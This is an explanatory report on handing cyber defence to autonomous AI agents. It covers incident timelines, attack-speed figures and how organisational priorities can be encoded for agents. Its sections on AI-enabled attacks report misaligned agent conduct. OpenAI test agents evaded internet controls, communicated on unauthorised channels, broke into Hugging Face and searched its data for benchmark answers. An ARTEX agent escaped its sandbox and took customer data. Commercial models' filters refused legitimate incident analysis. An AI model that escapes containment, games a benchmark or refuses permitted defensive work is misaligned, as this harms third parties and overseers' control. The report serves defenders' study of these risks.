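# Delegating cyber defence to autonomous AI agents

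## What is handed over when an AI agent is put in charge of defence?

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software that detects attacks on an organisation's computers and responds to them without a person approving each step. Its newest form relies on AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through tools to achieve a goal, with limited human direction. The tools are mostly those a security team already has for searching logs, disabling accounts, cutting machines off from the network and restoring files from backups. An organisation that delegates its defence gives an agent access to these tools and a statement of its security priorities, meaning what to protect first and what losses or interruptions it will accept to protect it. It also gives the agent delegated authority, which is the set of actions the agent may take in the organisation's name without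 a person approving each one. Much of the interest in this arrangement comes from attackers' use of AI to automate parts of their own work, which leaves people less time to respond.

### An ordinary intrusion

Today this work is done by a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations staff their own centre and others hire a contractor. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups the work under detecting, responding and recovering. When responding, staff investigate what happened, decide what to do about it, and contain the intrusion (stop it from spreading), for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. They then repair the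 damage by deleting malware, shutting breached accounts and fixing the flaws that let the intruder in.

Victims of cyber-attacks do not often publish a full timeline. The British Library, the United Kingdom's national library, did so in *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), which covers an attack that was ordinary in most respects. In October 2023 a ransomware gang, a criminal group that steals or scrambles data and demands payment, broke into the library's network.

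The first trace of the intruders dates from 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, on a server that let outside contractors and IT administrators log in remotely. Nobody knows exactly how they got in, because they destroyed servers and covered their tracks. They most likely used the login details of a privileged account, obtained through a deceptive email or by repeatedly guessing passwords. The server did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password, and the Library thinks this probably helped the attackers. In its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, blamed the escalation of the attack on an administrator account without that protection.

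Stolen credentials are a common way in, though not the most common. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the security firm Mandiant's 2025 investigations, reports that attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws (32% of intrusions), followed by deceiving someone over the phone (11%). SecurityWeek, reporting on the same data, put stolen credentials at 9%.

At this stage the centre's job is detection, which is mostly filtering. Logs record far more suspicious-looking events than people can read, so software reduces them to a set of alerts, some of which are false positives triggered by harmless activity. At the Library, the intruders began moving around the network at 23:32, three minutes after the first trace of them. Monitoring software blocked the activity at 00:21, and the IT security manager received the alert at 01:15.

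The next steps were investigation and decision. The manager extended the automatic block beyond its pre-set expiry, then scanned for vulnerabilities and watched the activity log. The scan found nothing, and the activity did not recur. At 07:00 the matter went to the infrastructure team, who analysed the logs in detail, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day. The British Library now believes the visit was reconnaissance for the main attack.

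Two days later, at 01:30 on Saturday 28 October, the gang took 440GB of data from the network, as the Library learned afterwards from its internet provider. Staff recognised a major incident at 07:35, when one of them could not log in. The gang took about 600GB in all. They copied whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel drives, searched the network for file names containing words such as "passport", and used the Library's own administration tools to copy 22 databases. They also encrypted or destroyed many of the servers. By the time staff noticed, there was little left to contain, although separate software stopped the encryption on laptops and desktops. Recovery took months. The Library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working machines to restore them to, and a searchable catalogue returned only on 15 January 2024.

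The software in this case did fairly well, intervening 52 minutes after the first trace of the intruders. A person then judged that the account was safe to reopen, which may have let the main attack through. The route of that attack remains uncertain, so nobody can show that a longer block would have stopped it.

A different weakness appears in a breach that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, investigated at another federal agency and described in 2025. Intruders entered on 11 July 2024 through a known flaw in a public-facing server, guessed passwords by brute force, and moved to a web server and then to a database server. On 15 July the breached agency's security software raised an alert about one of their tools, but nobody saw it. The operations centre acted only after new alerts on 31 July, when it contained the database server and began to investigate. Outside help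 then arrived slowly because the agency's response plan, which it had not tested for a long time, had no procedure for giving outsiders access to its security tools.

Delays of this length are normal. Kutscher reports that in 2025 the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An agent that reads every alert at any hour would plausibly have helped the federal agency. It is much less clear that one would have helped the Library, where competent people read the alert and drew the wrong conclusion.

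### Three kinds of delegation

Putting an agent in charge can mean letting it carry out a response that someone else has chosen, letting it choose the response, or letting it decide what matters most.

Organisations have long delegated the job of carrying out responses. In the case of the Library's automatic block, people had decided in advance that a certain pattern of activity justified a block of a certain length, and the software applied the rule. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider configuring their systems to automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also suggest considering whether internet and cloud providers should act on the organisation's behalf against, for example, large floods of hostile traffic. They add that incident handlers should still be able to choose containment measures manually.

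Choosing the response is harder to delegate, because every option has a drawback. A team can throw an intruder out immediately, or watch for longer to learn how far the intrusion reaches, at the risk of further damage. Isolating a server protects the data on it but interrupts everyone who uses it. Under NIST's guidance, an incident policy should therefore state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and senior leaders may reserve for themselves the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service. At the Library, the decisions to extend the block and later to lift it were choices of this sort.

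Organisations usually decide what matters most well before any alert. In 2020 the British Library introduced multi-factor authentication for email and other cloud applications but left out its own servers, for reasons of practicality, cost and disruption to other programmes. Staff recorded the gap as a risk, though the Library concedes that it perhaps underrated the consequences. Managers had therefore weighed security against money and convenience three years before the attack.

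Defenders also have to set priorities during an incident. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and they call weighing risk and setting priorities "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. The factors they list include how critical the affected system is, how the incident affects operations and data, how far the attacker has got, and how easily the organisation could recover.

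To delegate only the choice of response, an organisation has to tell the agent its priorities. Otherwise it delegates those too, probably without meaning to. Suppose an agent finds signs of an intruder on a payroll server the day before payday. Whether it should isolate the server depends on how bad a missed payday would be compared with a possible theft of staff records. If nobody has ranked the two, the agent has to rank them itself when it chooses.

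### One alert, handled three ways

A playbook is a response procedure written in advance. Playbooks began as steps for people to follow, and many organisations now use software to run them when a given alert fires. The Library's alert of 26 October is a good case for comparing a playbook with an agent, though only the first of the three versions below resembles what happened.

Under a fixed playbook, the suspicious activity matches a rule, so the software blocks it, notifies the manager and sets a timer. When the timer runs out, the software lifts the block unless a person steps in. It does the same thing every time, regardless of who owns the account or what else is happening that night. The advantage is that someone can read the rule beforehand and know what the software will do.

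An agent that recommends would investigate the same alert. It could fetch the server's login records, find out whose account it was and what privileges it had, trace which other machines the account had touched since 23:32, and notice that the server required only a password. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main difference from older monitoring, which compares a fixed stream of data with fixed thresholds. An agent keeps track of context across events, widens its search to related users and machines, and pulls more logs when the first signs warrant it. It would then send the manager a proposal, perhaps to keep the account disabled and isolate the server, and do nothing further until the manager was awake to accept or reject it.

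An agent that acts would make the same enquiries and then isolate the server itself, saving the time the manager would have taken. But a false positive would also have immediate consequences. The server was the way in for outside contractors and the Library's own administrators, so a mistaken isolation could lock out the people best placed to correct it. Autonomy also doesn't guarantee better judgement. The infrastructure team read the logs in detail and found nothing obviously malicious. An agent with authority to restore access might have read the same logs, reached the same conclusion, and reopened the account sooner than they did.

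*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) treats who holds the authority to decide as more important than the technique. It calls a defence agentic only if the system selects among several permitted responses and acts without a person authorising it at that moment. People still approve the design and the limits beforehand. By this test a playbook is not agentic, because it executes an action that a person has already approved. Neither is a system that waits for confirmation, however sophisticated its analysis.

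Lazer and colleagues use a more gradual scale with five levels. It runs from a model that gives one fixed answer per request, through systems that use tools according to preset logic, to systems that plan, act and learn continuously, which they rate as very high risk and hard to audit. This scale is useful for describing products, but the sharper test of whether an agent can act before a person has agreed seems better for an organisation deciding what to hand over, because that is what changes the organisation's exposure. The same agent may need approval for some actions and not for others. An owner might let it disable an ordinary user's account without asking, but require it to stop at an approval gate, a point where a person must authorise the next action, before it disconnects a server.

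### How active is active defence?

Everything so far concerns the defender's own machines and accounts, but active defence also engages the attacker. Its mildest form is deception, which means planting false systems, data or credentials so that an intruder reveals itself or wastes effort. A file of fake passwords that no employee has reason to open makes a simple alarm. Such deception is accepted enough that Nelson and colleagues include it in routine monitoring.

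Some defenders also steer an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can observe it. The NIST guidance tells teams to consult their lawyers first and warns that delaying containment to watch an intruder can be dangerous, since the intruder may reach other systems in the meantime. A further step is to act outside the defender's own network, such as by working with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. The most extreme step is hacking back, which means entering or damaging the attacker's computers in response to an attack. It raises legal problems that decoys mostly do not.

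Writers use "active defence" for different parts of this range. The US Department of Defense defines it, for warfare in general, as the use of limited offensive action and counterattacks. Some security specialists apply it to measures that touch nobody else's computers, such as constantly moving and re-encrypting data, or automating the response to incidents. The *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), produced by a NATO research group, uses it for agents that would hunt enemy malware on friendly military networks. An instruction to an agent to "defend actively" therefore means little until someone specifies whose computers it may touch.

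### From automatic blocking to language-model agents

The oldest automated defences, such as antivirus programs that quarantine a file, carry out a single fixed response. Scripts and playbooks later chained such responses together. The pressure to automate grew with the workload. According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were relatively rare when the previous edition of the NIST guide appeared in 2012, and teams usually resolved them within a day or two. They report that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

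Research on systems that would do more than follow a script gathered pace in 2016. That year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which software found and exploited flaws in other software without human help at any stage. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats the contest as a landmark in the automation of security. NATO also set up a research group on autonomous agents for cyber defence that year. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) explains the group's reasoning. Human operators would not be able to easily reach the vehicles, sensors and weapons on future military networks, or respond to attacks on them fast enough, so the defending software would have to run on the machines themselves.

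*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), a later overview of the idea, says the group's agent was meant to be "a doer, not merely a watcher", and argues that autonomous defenders must replace human-based defence. That is a forecast by people who favour the technology. The project, which ran until 2020, set out to produce a reference architecture and a technical roadmap, neither of which is evidence that such an agent works against a real opponent.

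According to Xu and colleagues, agents built before large language models relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, and adapted poorly to situations their designers had not foreseen. From 2020 onwards, researchers combined these models with tools and the retrieval of outside information, which turned programs that answered questions into systems that carry out long sequences of actions. These agents accept instructions in ordinary language, so an organisation can at least try to give them priorities as well as rules.

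Commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Security Copilot now help analysts sort phishing reports and respond to incidents. A worldwide shortage of security staff, which Lazer and colleagues put at nearly four million, encourages their adoption. But in July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues judged that most working systems, especially in critical infrastructure, still operate under predefined rules and human oversight. They described defences that choose their own responses without real-time human intervention as "largely conceptual or early stage".

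## How fast are AI-enabled attacks, and what time is left for human decisions?

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, and outsiders had little way to check the percentage. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, responded by building an attacking agent called Zealot to see what such systems could do in a live cloud environment.

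Security companies now often argue that software running most of an attack can finish before a person has decided what to do, so the defence must also run at software speed. The campaign gave weight to this argument, which is right only if real attacks are that fast and an agent could speed up the slow part of the defence. Anthropic's percentage measures labour, not time, so it doesn't show whether either condition is met. Attackers, like defenders, also lose time when they stop to consult people.

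### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face used AI to find and reconstruct the attack. The attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, and bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in one product, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies as Artifactory, a system that supplies software packages to other machines.

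Fortune (2026) reported that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. The research institute METR, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

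Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the defenders' side. The agents got in by supplying a malicious dataset to the system that processes datasets. It exploited two weaknesses, one in a loader that ran code from the dataset and one in the handling of a configuration template, which let the agents run commands on a single processing machine. From there they gained deeper access to the server, collected cloud credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They worked from many short-lived sandboxes and kept moving their control servers, which makes blocking individual addresses less useful.

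Hugging Face's monitoring already used a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and correlating several of these signals exposed the intrusion. Responders then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate is plausible, but the company did no parallel manual analysis for comparison.

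The responders first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that proprietary models are dangerous to rely on during an attack. His business is built around open models, which gives him a reason to favour them, but the blocked requests did delay the response.

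AI shortened detection and analysis. Hugging Face credits the containment to teams who worked around the clock to close the two weaknesses, revoke credentials and rebuild the affected machines. It does not claim that agents chose or carried out these steps. The company also changed its alerting so that a severe signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay came from trying to reach a person.

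The defenders also did not face a determined thief. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent with the same access and orders to destroy data could have done much more harm in a weekend. Still, Hugging Face's human-paced response was faster than OpenAI's oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved by the time OpenAI asked it to.

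### The warnings of November 2026

By the autumn, criminals and state hackers were using agents deliberately. They usually use an agentic offensive framework, software in which language-model agents automate stages of a cyberattack. The best known, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026 as a free tool for authorised security testing. The operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX's author closed the project after attackers adopted it, but copies still circulate, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

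On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven pentesting framework, since at least August against targets from banks to hospitals. It said some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI is concerned that although the framework's noisy traffic may well trigger alerts, defenders then have little time to coordinate before the attackers achieve their goals.

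Google's warning followed on 16 November, when its threat-intelligence group reported its first case of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws with no human involved. As recently as September, the group had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The evidence came from an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. When a software maker released a security update, the framework compared the code before and after, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it against websites that had not yet installed the update.

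Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* shows that somebody built the whole attack chain and connected it to real targets. It draws a more sweeping conclusion from this and then recommends Google's own defensive products. The same server held stolen data, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google neither shows that an exploit written by the framework obtained it nor gives a number of victims. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a note in the configuration file called the system a pilot. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

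CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November, is the most restrained of these warnings. CISA says it has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations but, as MeriTalk notes, did not say how many. The alert uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents" because US government documents of late 2026 prefer "super intelligence" to "AI", regardless of how capable the systems are. CISA assesses that the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along a wider variety of paths, while the techniques they use and the flaws they target stay the same.

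More attempts do not mean proportionately more successes. The security firm CrowdStrike says a China-linked group aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and confirmed further activity by the intruders inside nine of them. A person steered those agents at key decision points. Another firm, Check Point, read the databases of ten ARTEX installations that their operators had left exposed. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operators set 292 objectives and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages with no further prompting. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the campaign earned nothing, partly because agents sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft.

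### What the timing figures measure

Almost every published figure on the speed of these attacks comes from a company that sells defences against them. The three-hour figure in the FBI's alert is not independent either, since Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report on the alert, attributes it to Microsoft. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) details a case Microsoft had described, in which a Chinese state-aligned group made more than 151,000 failed password attempts against Microsoft 365 accounts and had privileged access in less than three hours.

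The figures also start and stop their clocks at different points.

| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (one case) | Agent searches the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked secrets | Agent takes data from the victim's cloud store for keys | Microsoft, in Help Net Security |
| 8 minutes (average) | First infection | Attacker uses stolen credentials | Elastic, in MeriTalk |
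| 15 minutes (one case) | Attacker has a compromised account | Attacker has deep system access | Google, in Help Net Security |
| Under 3 hours (one case) | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Microsoft, in Help Net Security |
| Under 6 hours (one case) | Attacker plans a credential-stealing campaign | Agents have carried it out | Google, in Help Net Security |

Most of these are single cases, presumably chosen because they were fast, and nobody has published the full distribution of attack speeds. The five-minute theft is perhaps the least useful for judging response times, because the agent found a working secret that someone had left in public. Much of those five minutes therefore passed outside the victim's network, where its security team could not detect anything. Elastic's average, as MeriTalk reports it, is not specific to AI-run attacks.

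The median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. This is consistent with the vendors' much shorter times, which measure how soon attackers reached something valuable rather than how long victims took to notice. An intruder can take data within 15 minutes and still go unnoticed for two weeks.

AI also shortens the time an organisation has to prevent an intrusion. In August 2026, two flaws were disclosed in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Security researchers had working exploits within a day, according to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign against hundreds of organisations began four days after disclosure, and that its operator probably used AI to build the exploits and the target list. At one victim, the attacker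 went from initial access to full administrator rights within minutes. That left defenders almost no time to respond, after having four days to install the update before the campaign began.

### Where a response spends its time

A response to an intrusion uses up time in four places: the alert has to reach someone, who investigates, decides what to do, and then does it. Containment prevents a particular loss only if

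alert + investigation + decision + action < time the attacker needs to cause the loss,

with both sides counted from the first trace of the attacker.

At the British Library, the automatic block came after 52 minutes, the alert reached the security manager after 106 minutes, and the infrastructure team took over after seven and a half hours. If the attackers had needed three hours to do their damage, the manager would have had 74 minutes to investigate, decide and act, and the infrastructure team would have arrived four and a half hours too late. If they had needed only 15 minutes, even the automatic block would have come too late. An agent that only took over the manager's decision would not have helped in that case, because the alert would have arrived after the damage was done.

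**The alert** should become easier to raise, at least for now, because ARTEX does not try to hide by default. It sends bursts of varied requests and retries rapidly, and the password attack on Microsoft 365 peaked at 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute. CISA tells organisations to look for such bursts and for security tools that have stopped working. A simple threshold rule, like an agent, can watch for these signs at any hour, and it is enough to detect 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute. Agents are more useful against quiet attackers, whose traces make sense only in combination, as at Hugging Face. Google and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warn that future frameworks may well be stealthier.

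Noisy activity also helps defenders only when someone is monitoring for it. In the autumn, an ARTEX agent that a researcher was testing escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from the software company WorkOS. The company admitted it was slow to detect the unauthorised requests.

The evidence for using agents is strongest in investigation, because much of that work consists of gathering and comparing records. Elastic claims that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week to combining data from disconnected tools. Investigating Hugging Face's 17,000 events is an example of work that agents can do quickly. They can also reach wrong conclusions quickly, and an organisation saves no time if it acts on a mistaken reconstruction and leaves the real intruder in place.

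Decisions are harder to speed up than alerts. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says an alert may take seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". Staff spend part of that hour finding out what the system does and who depends on it, which an agent could look up, and the rest finding someone with the authority to accept the interruption. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gives the example of a person at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and must work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

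Organisations can save much of this time without an agent by settling the question beforehand. CISA recommends naming people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. One security executive quoted by Zurier sees a similar point in Countershift, a programme the FBI announced on 1 December, which is that organisations should decide in advance who may act and give them the means. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further in a draft based partly on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs. It lists approval chains that require human sign-off among the hardest gaps to close, and wants business leaders to decide which decisions they can delegate to agents. This is the judgement of people under pressure, some of whom had already been breached by attackers using these frameworks. It is evidence of where they feel the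 delay, but not of whether an agent would decide well.

**Action** has quick and slow parts. Software can disable an account or cut a machine off from the network almost at once. Replacing every exposed credential and rebuilding servers takes much longer, though most of that can wait until the intruder is out. According to Soha, the FBI advises organisations to preserve logs and other evidence before they revoke compromised credentials, but without delaying emergency containment. An agent could copy the logs faster than a person could, but it would need instructions about what to do when there isn't time to both preserve evidence and contain the attack.

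### Reducing exposure instead

There is a serious case that the focus on response time is misplaced. If the frameworks use familiar techniques on familiar weaknesses, familiar defences still stop them, and a defence that blocks an attack outright requires no urgent decision. Most of CISA's alert follows this reasoning, and none of it tells organisations to deploy defending agents. It tells them to take systems off the public internet, install updates promptly, require strong multi-factor authentication, give each account only the permissions it needs, and divide networks so that an intruder cannot easily move from one part to another.

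Roth argues for what he calls defensive minimalism. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough for attackers to examine any organisation closely, including its old interfaces, forgotten subdomains and the history of its code, so obscurity no longer protects anyone. Since faster detection does not speed up the slow decision that follows, Roth would have organisations keep only the features, long-lived credentials and supplier connections they can justify, and withdraw some services altogether. The FBI's finding that ARTEX is particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and internal sales tools, supports his premise.

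Christopher Frenz, who leads a project on "subtractive security" at OWASP, a software-security organisation, has tried to measure this kind of work. His Path Erasure Rate is the number of attack paths an organisation has removed, divided by the number it could remove. A change that defeats five attack techniques on 1,000 machines removes 5,000 paths, so it should come before a change that defeats one technique on the same machines and removes 1,000. Assessors have to count the paths themselves, so two teams can get different totals for the same network. Frenz replies in Help Net Security's *OWASP's subtractive security project measures the attack paths you erased* (2026) that rough counts still put the changes in the right order. He adds that fewer paths mean fewer meaningless alerts, which would also make detection faster.

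John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, draws a different conclusion from nearly the same facts as CISA. In the Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he says that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale, and that defenders who rely on manual effort risk falling behind unless they adopt agentic defence. Google sells agentic defence, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, he has a point against CISA's advice, because organisations have known about these basics for years and have not managed to carry them out. If the time between an update and an attack shrinks from weeks to days, a team that installs updates by hand will miss more of them.

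That supports using agents to find and fix weaknesses, and probably to sort alerts. Letting an agent shut down a server without human approval would need further evidence about how often the agent is right and how much harm its mistakes do. Roth's argument also has a gap, because an organisation can't remove exposure that its work depends on. Hugging Face couldn't stop accepting datasets from strangers, though it could fix the two weaknesses in how it processed them once it knew of them. Fixing them earlier would have stopped the July attack by that route. Some attacks will also use flaws for which no update exists yet. Google counted an average of eight exploits of such flaws a month in 2025, and 22 in August 2026.

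The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a position between Roth's and Hultquist's. It expects agentic defence to eventually become the best answer to these attacks, but says such programmes will need time to mature and that basic security should come first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Starting with basic security makes sense for most organisations, because removing an unused service helps against both fast and slow attackers and leaves a future agent fewer systems to defend. The case for delegating containment is strongest for systems that have to stay exposed, and only where an attacker could do serious damage before an authorised person could be expected to respond.

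## How are an organisation's priorities turned into something an agent can act on?

An agent with authority to contain an intrusion has to weigh the interruption containment would cause against the loss it would prevent. Experienced staff can do this from their knowledge of the business, so an organisation can leave much of the reasoning unwritten. An agent has only what the organisation gives it and what it can look up. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, people set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions. The guidance adds that such systems work towards outcomes even when their objectives are loosely defined. A vague instruction therefore won't necessarily make an agent stop and ask.

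### From a board's sentence to an agent's choice

Suppose an online retailer's board decides that protecting customer data comes first, but the shop must stay open. One server stores the customer records and takes orders. If an intruder reaches that server, isolating it would protect the data but close the shop, so an agent can't tell from the board's decision whether to isolate it.

Turning a stated priority into something an agent can use starts with an inventory of machines, accounts and data that records what depends on what. Some machines are important only because other systems rely on them. For example, an agent that isolates a login server can close an online shop that relies on it, even if the server holds no customer data. Inventories tend to have gaps, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists finding unmonitored or hidden machines among the uses of AI in defence.

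The retailer then has to value each asset, usually with more than one number. Security staff distinguish confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it usable). The order server needs all three. The public product catalogue contains no secrets, but the retailer loses sales when the catalogue is down or shows the wrong prices. Money is a convenient common unit for a retailer. A hospital could also put a price on an hour without patient records, but its managers might reasonably refuse to let an agent use that price to make trade-offs.

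The next step is to set a risk appetite, the amount and kind of loss an organisation will accept in pursuit of its aims. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that leadership should name the processes it can't afford to have interrupted and those where an agent may act immediately. Where the agent may act immediately, leadership would accept that "maybe one or two percent" of its actions will be false positives that someone reverses by hand. His percentage is illustrative, not measured, but it is specific enough to check. If the retailer's agent isolated 1,000 laptops in a year and 60 of them turned out to be harmless, its false positive rate would be 6%, which is above the limit.

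The board will prohibit some actions outright, such as deleting the backups. The agent should rule these out before comparing its options, because if it weighs a forbidden action's harms against its benefits, it may eventually find a case where the benefits look larger. The agent is then left with a set of permitted actions and an objective, meaning a rule for comparing them.

### What existing ranking tools measure

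Security teams already use standard tools to rank much of their work. Most of these tools rank software flaws that are waiting for a fix, but an agent responding to an ongoing intrusion has to rank possible responses.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker can reach it, how hard it is to exploit, and how much harm it allows to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The published score is normally the same for everyone. An organisation can adjust it for the importance of its own systems, but must judge that importance first. CVSS severity is a poor guide to how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. This estimate covers attacks on any organisation, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack on the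 retailer's own server is or what one would cost.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers a few questions, and the answers lead to a course of action, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it at once. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, a vendor's guide, lists four inputs: whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can reliably automate the exploitation, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission. The last input includes asset value in the ranking, but only in broad categories.

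In June 2026 CISA drew on SSVC for Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal agencies how quickly to fix which flaws. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the directive, since it may shorten the time between the release of an update and the first attacks. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out its four questions:

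- Can outsiders reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploitation?
- Does success give the attacker partial or total control?

Each question has two possible answers, giving 16 combinations, each with its own deadline. In the worst combination, the agency has three days and must also check whether intruders have already got in. In the mildest, it can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Tenable, which sells software for this work, reports in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) that CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws. CISA found that 1% fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait.

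Software can apply the directive with very little human judgement. CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions, so the agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach the machine. The drawback of this simplicity is that the directive drops SSVC's question about the mission. A payroll server and a server for the canteen menu get the same deadline if they have the same flaw and exposure.

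Even a scheme this simple is easy to copy wrongly. Summaries of it differ on flaws that attackers already exploit but can't automate, and that give total control of an internal machine. Tenable puts these in the three-day group, while SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* implies a longer deadline. An organisation that gives an agent these rules should use the directive's own table rather than a summary. More organisations will soon face this task, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made rules aligned with the directive mandatory by 7 December 2026.

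The directive also treats each flaw separately, but attackers often combine them. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* gives the example of one flaw in an exposed web server and another in an internal login system. Either flaw alone could wait to be fixed, but together they let an attacker go from the internet to control of the whole network. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, similarly says in SecurityWeek that the directive ignores whether a vulnerable machine lies on a path to such accounts. The gap is real, though both companies sell products that address it.

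None of these tools accounts for the disruption caused by an agent's own actions, which is a bigger omission for an agent that has to contain an attack. A patch usually requires only a short, planned interruption, so a team can often rank patches solely by how dangerous the flaws are, but isolating the order server closes the shop.

### The decision problem in symbols

Researchers often describe this kind of choice as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has a few parts, each of which corresponds to something in a security operations centre:

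- The state, *s*, is what is really happening on the network, such as which machines the intruder controls. The agent cannot see it directly.
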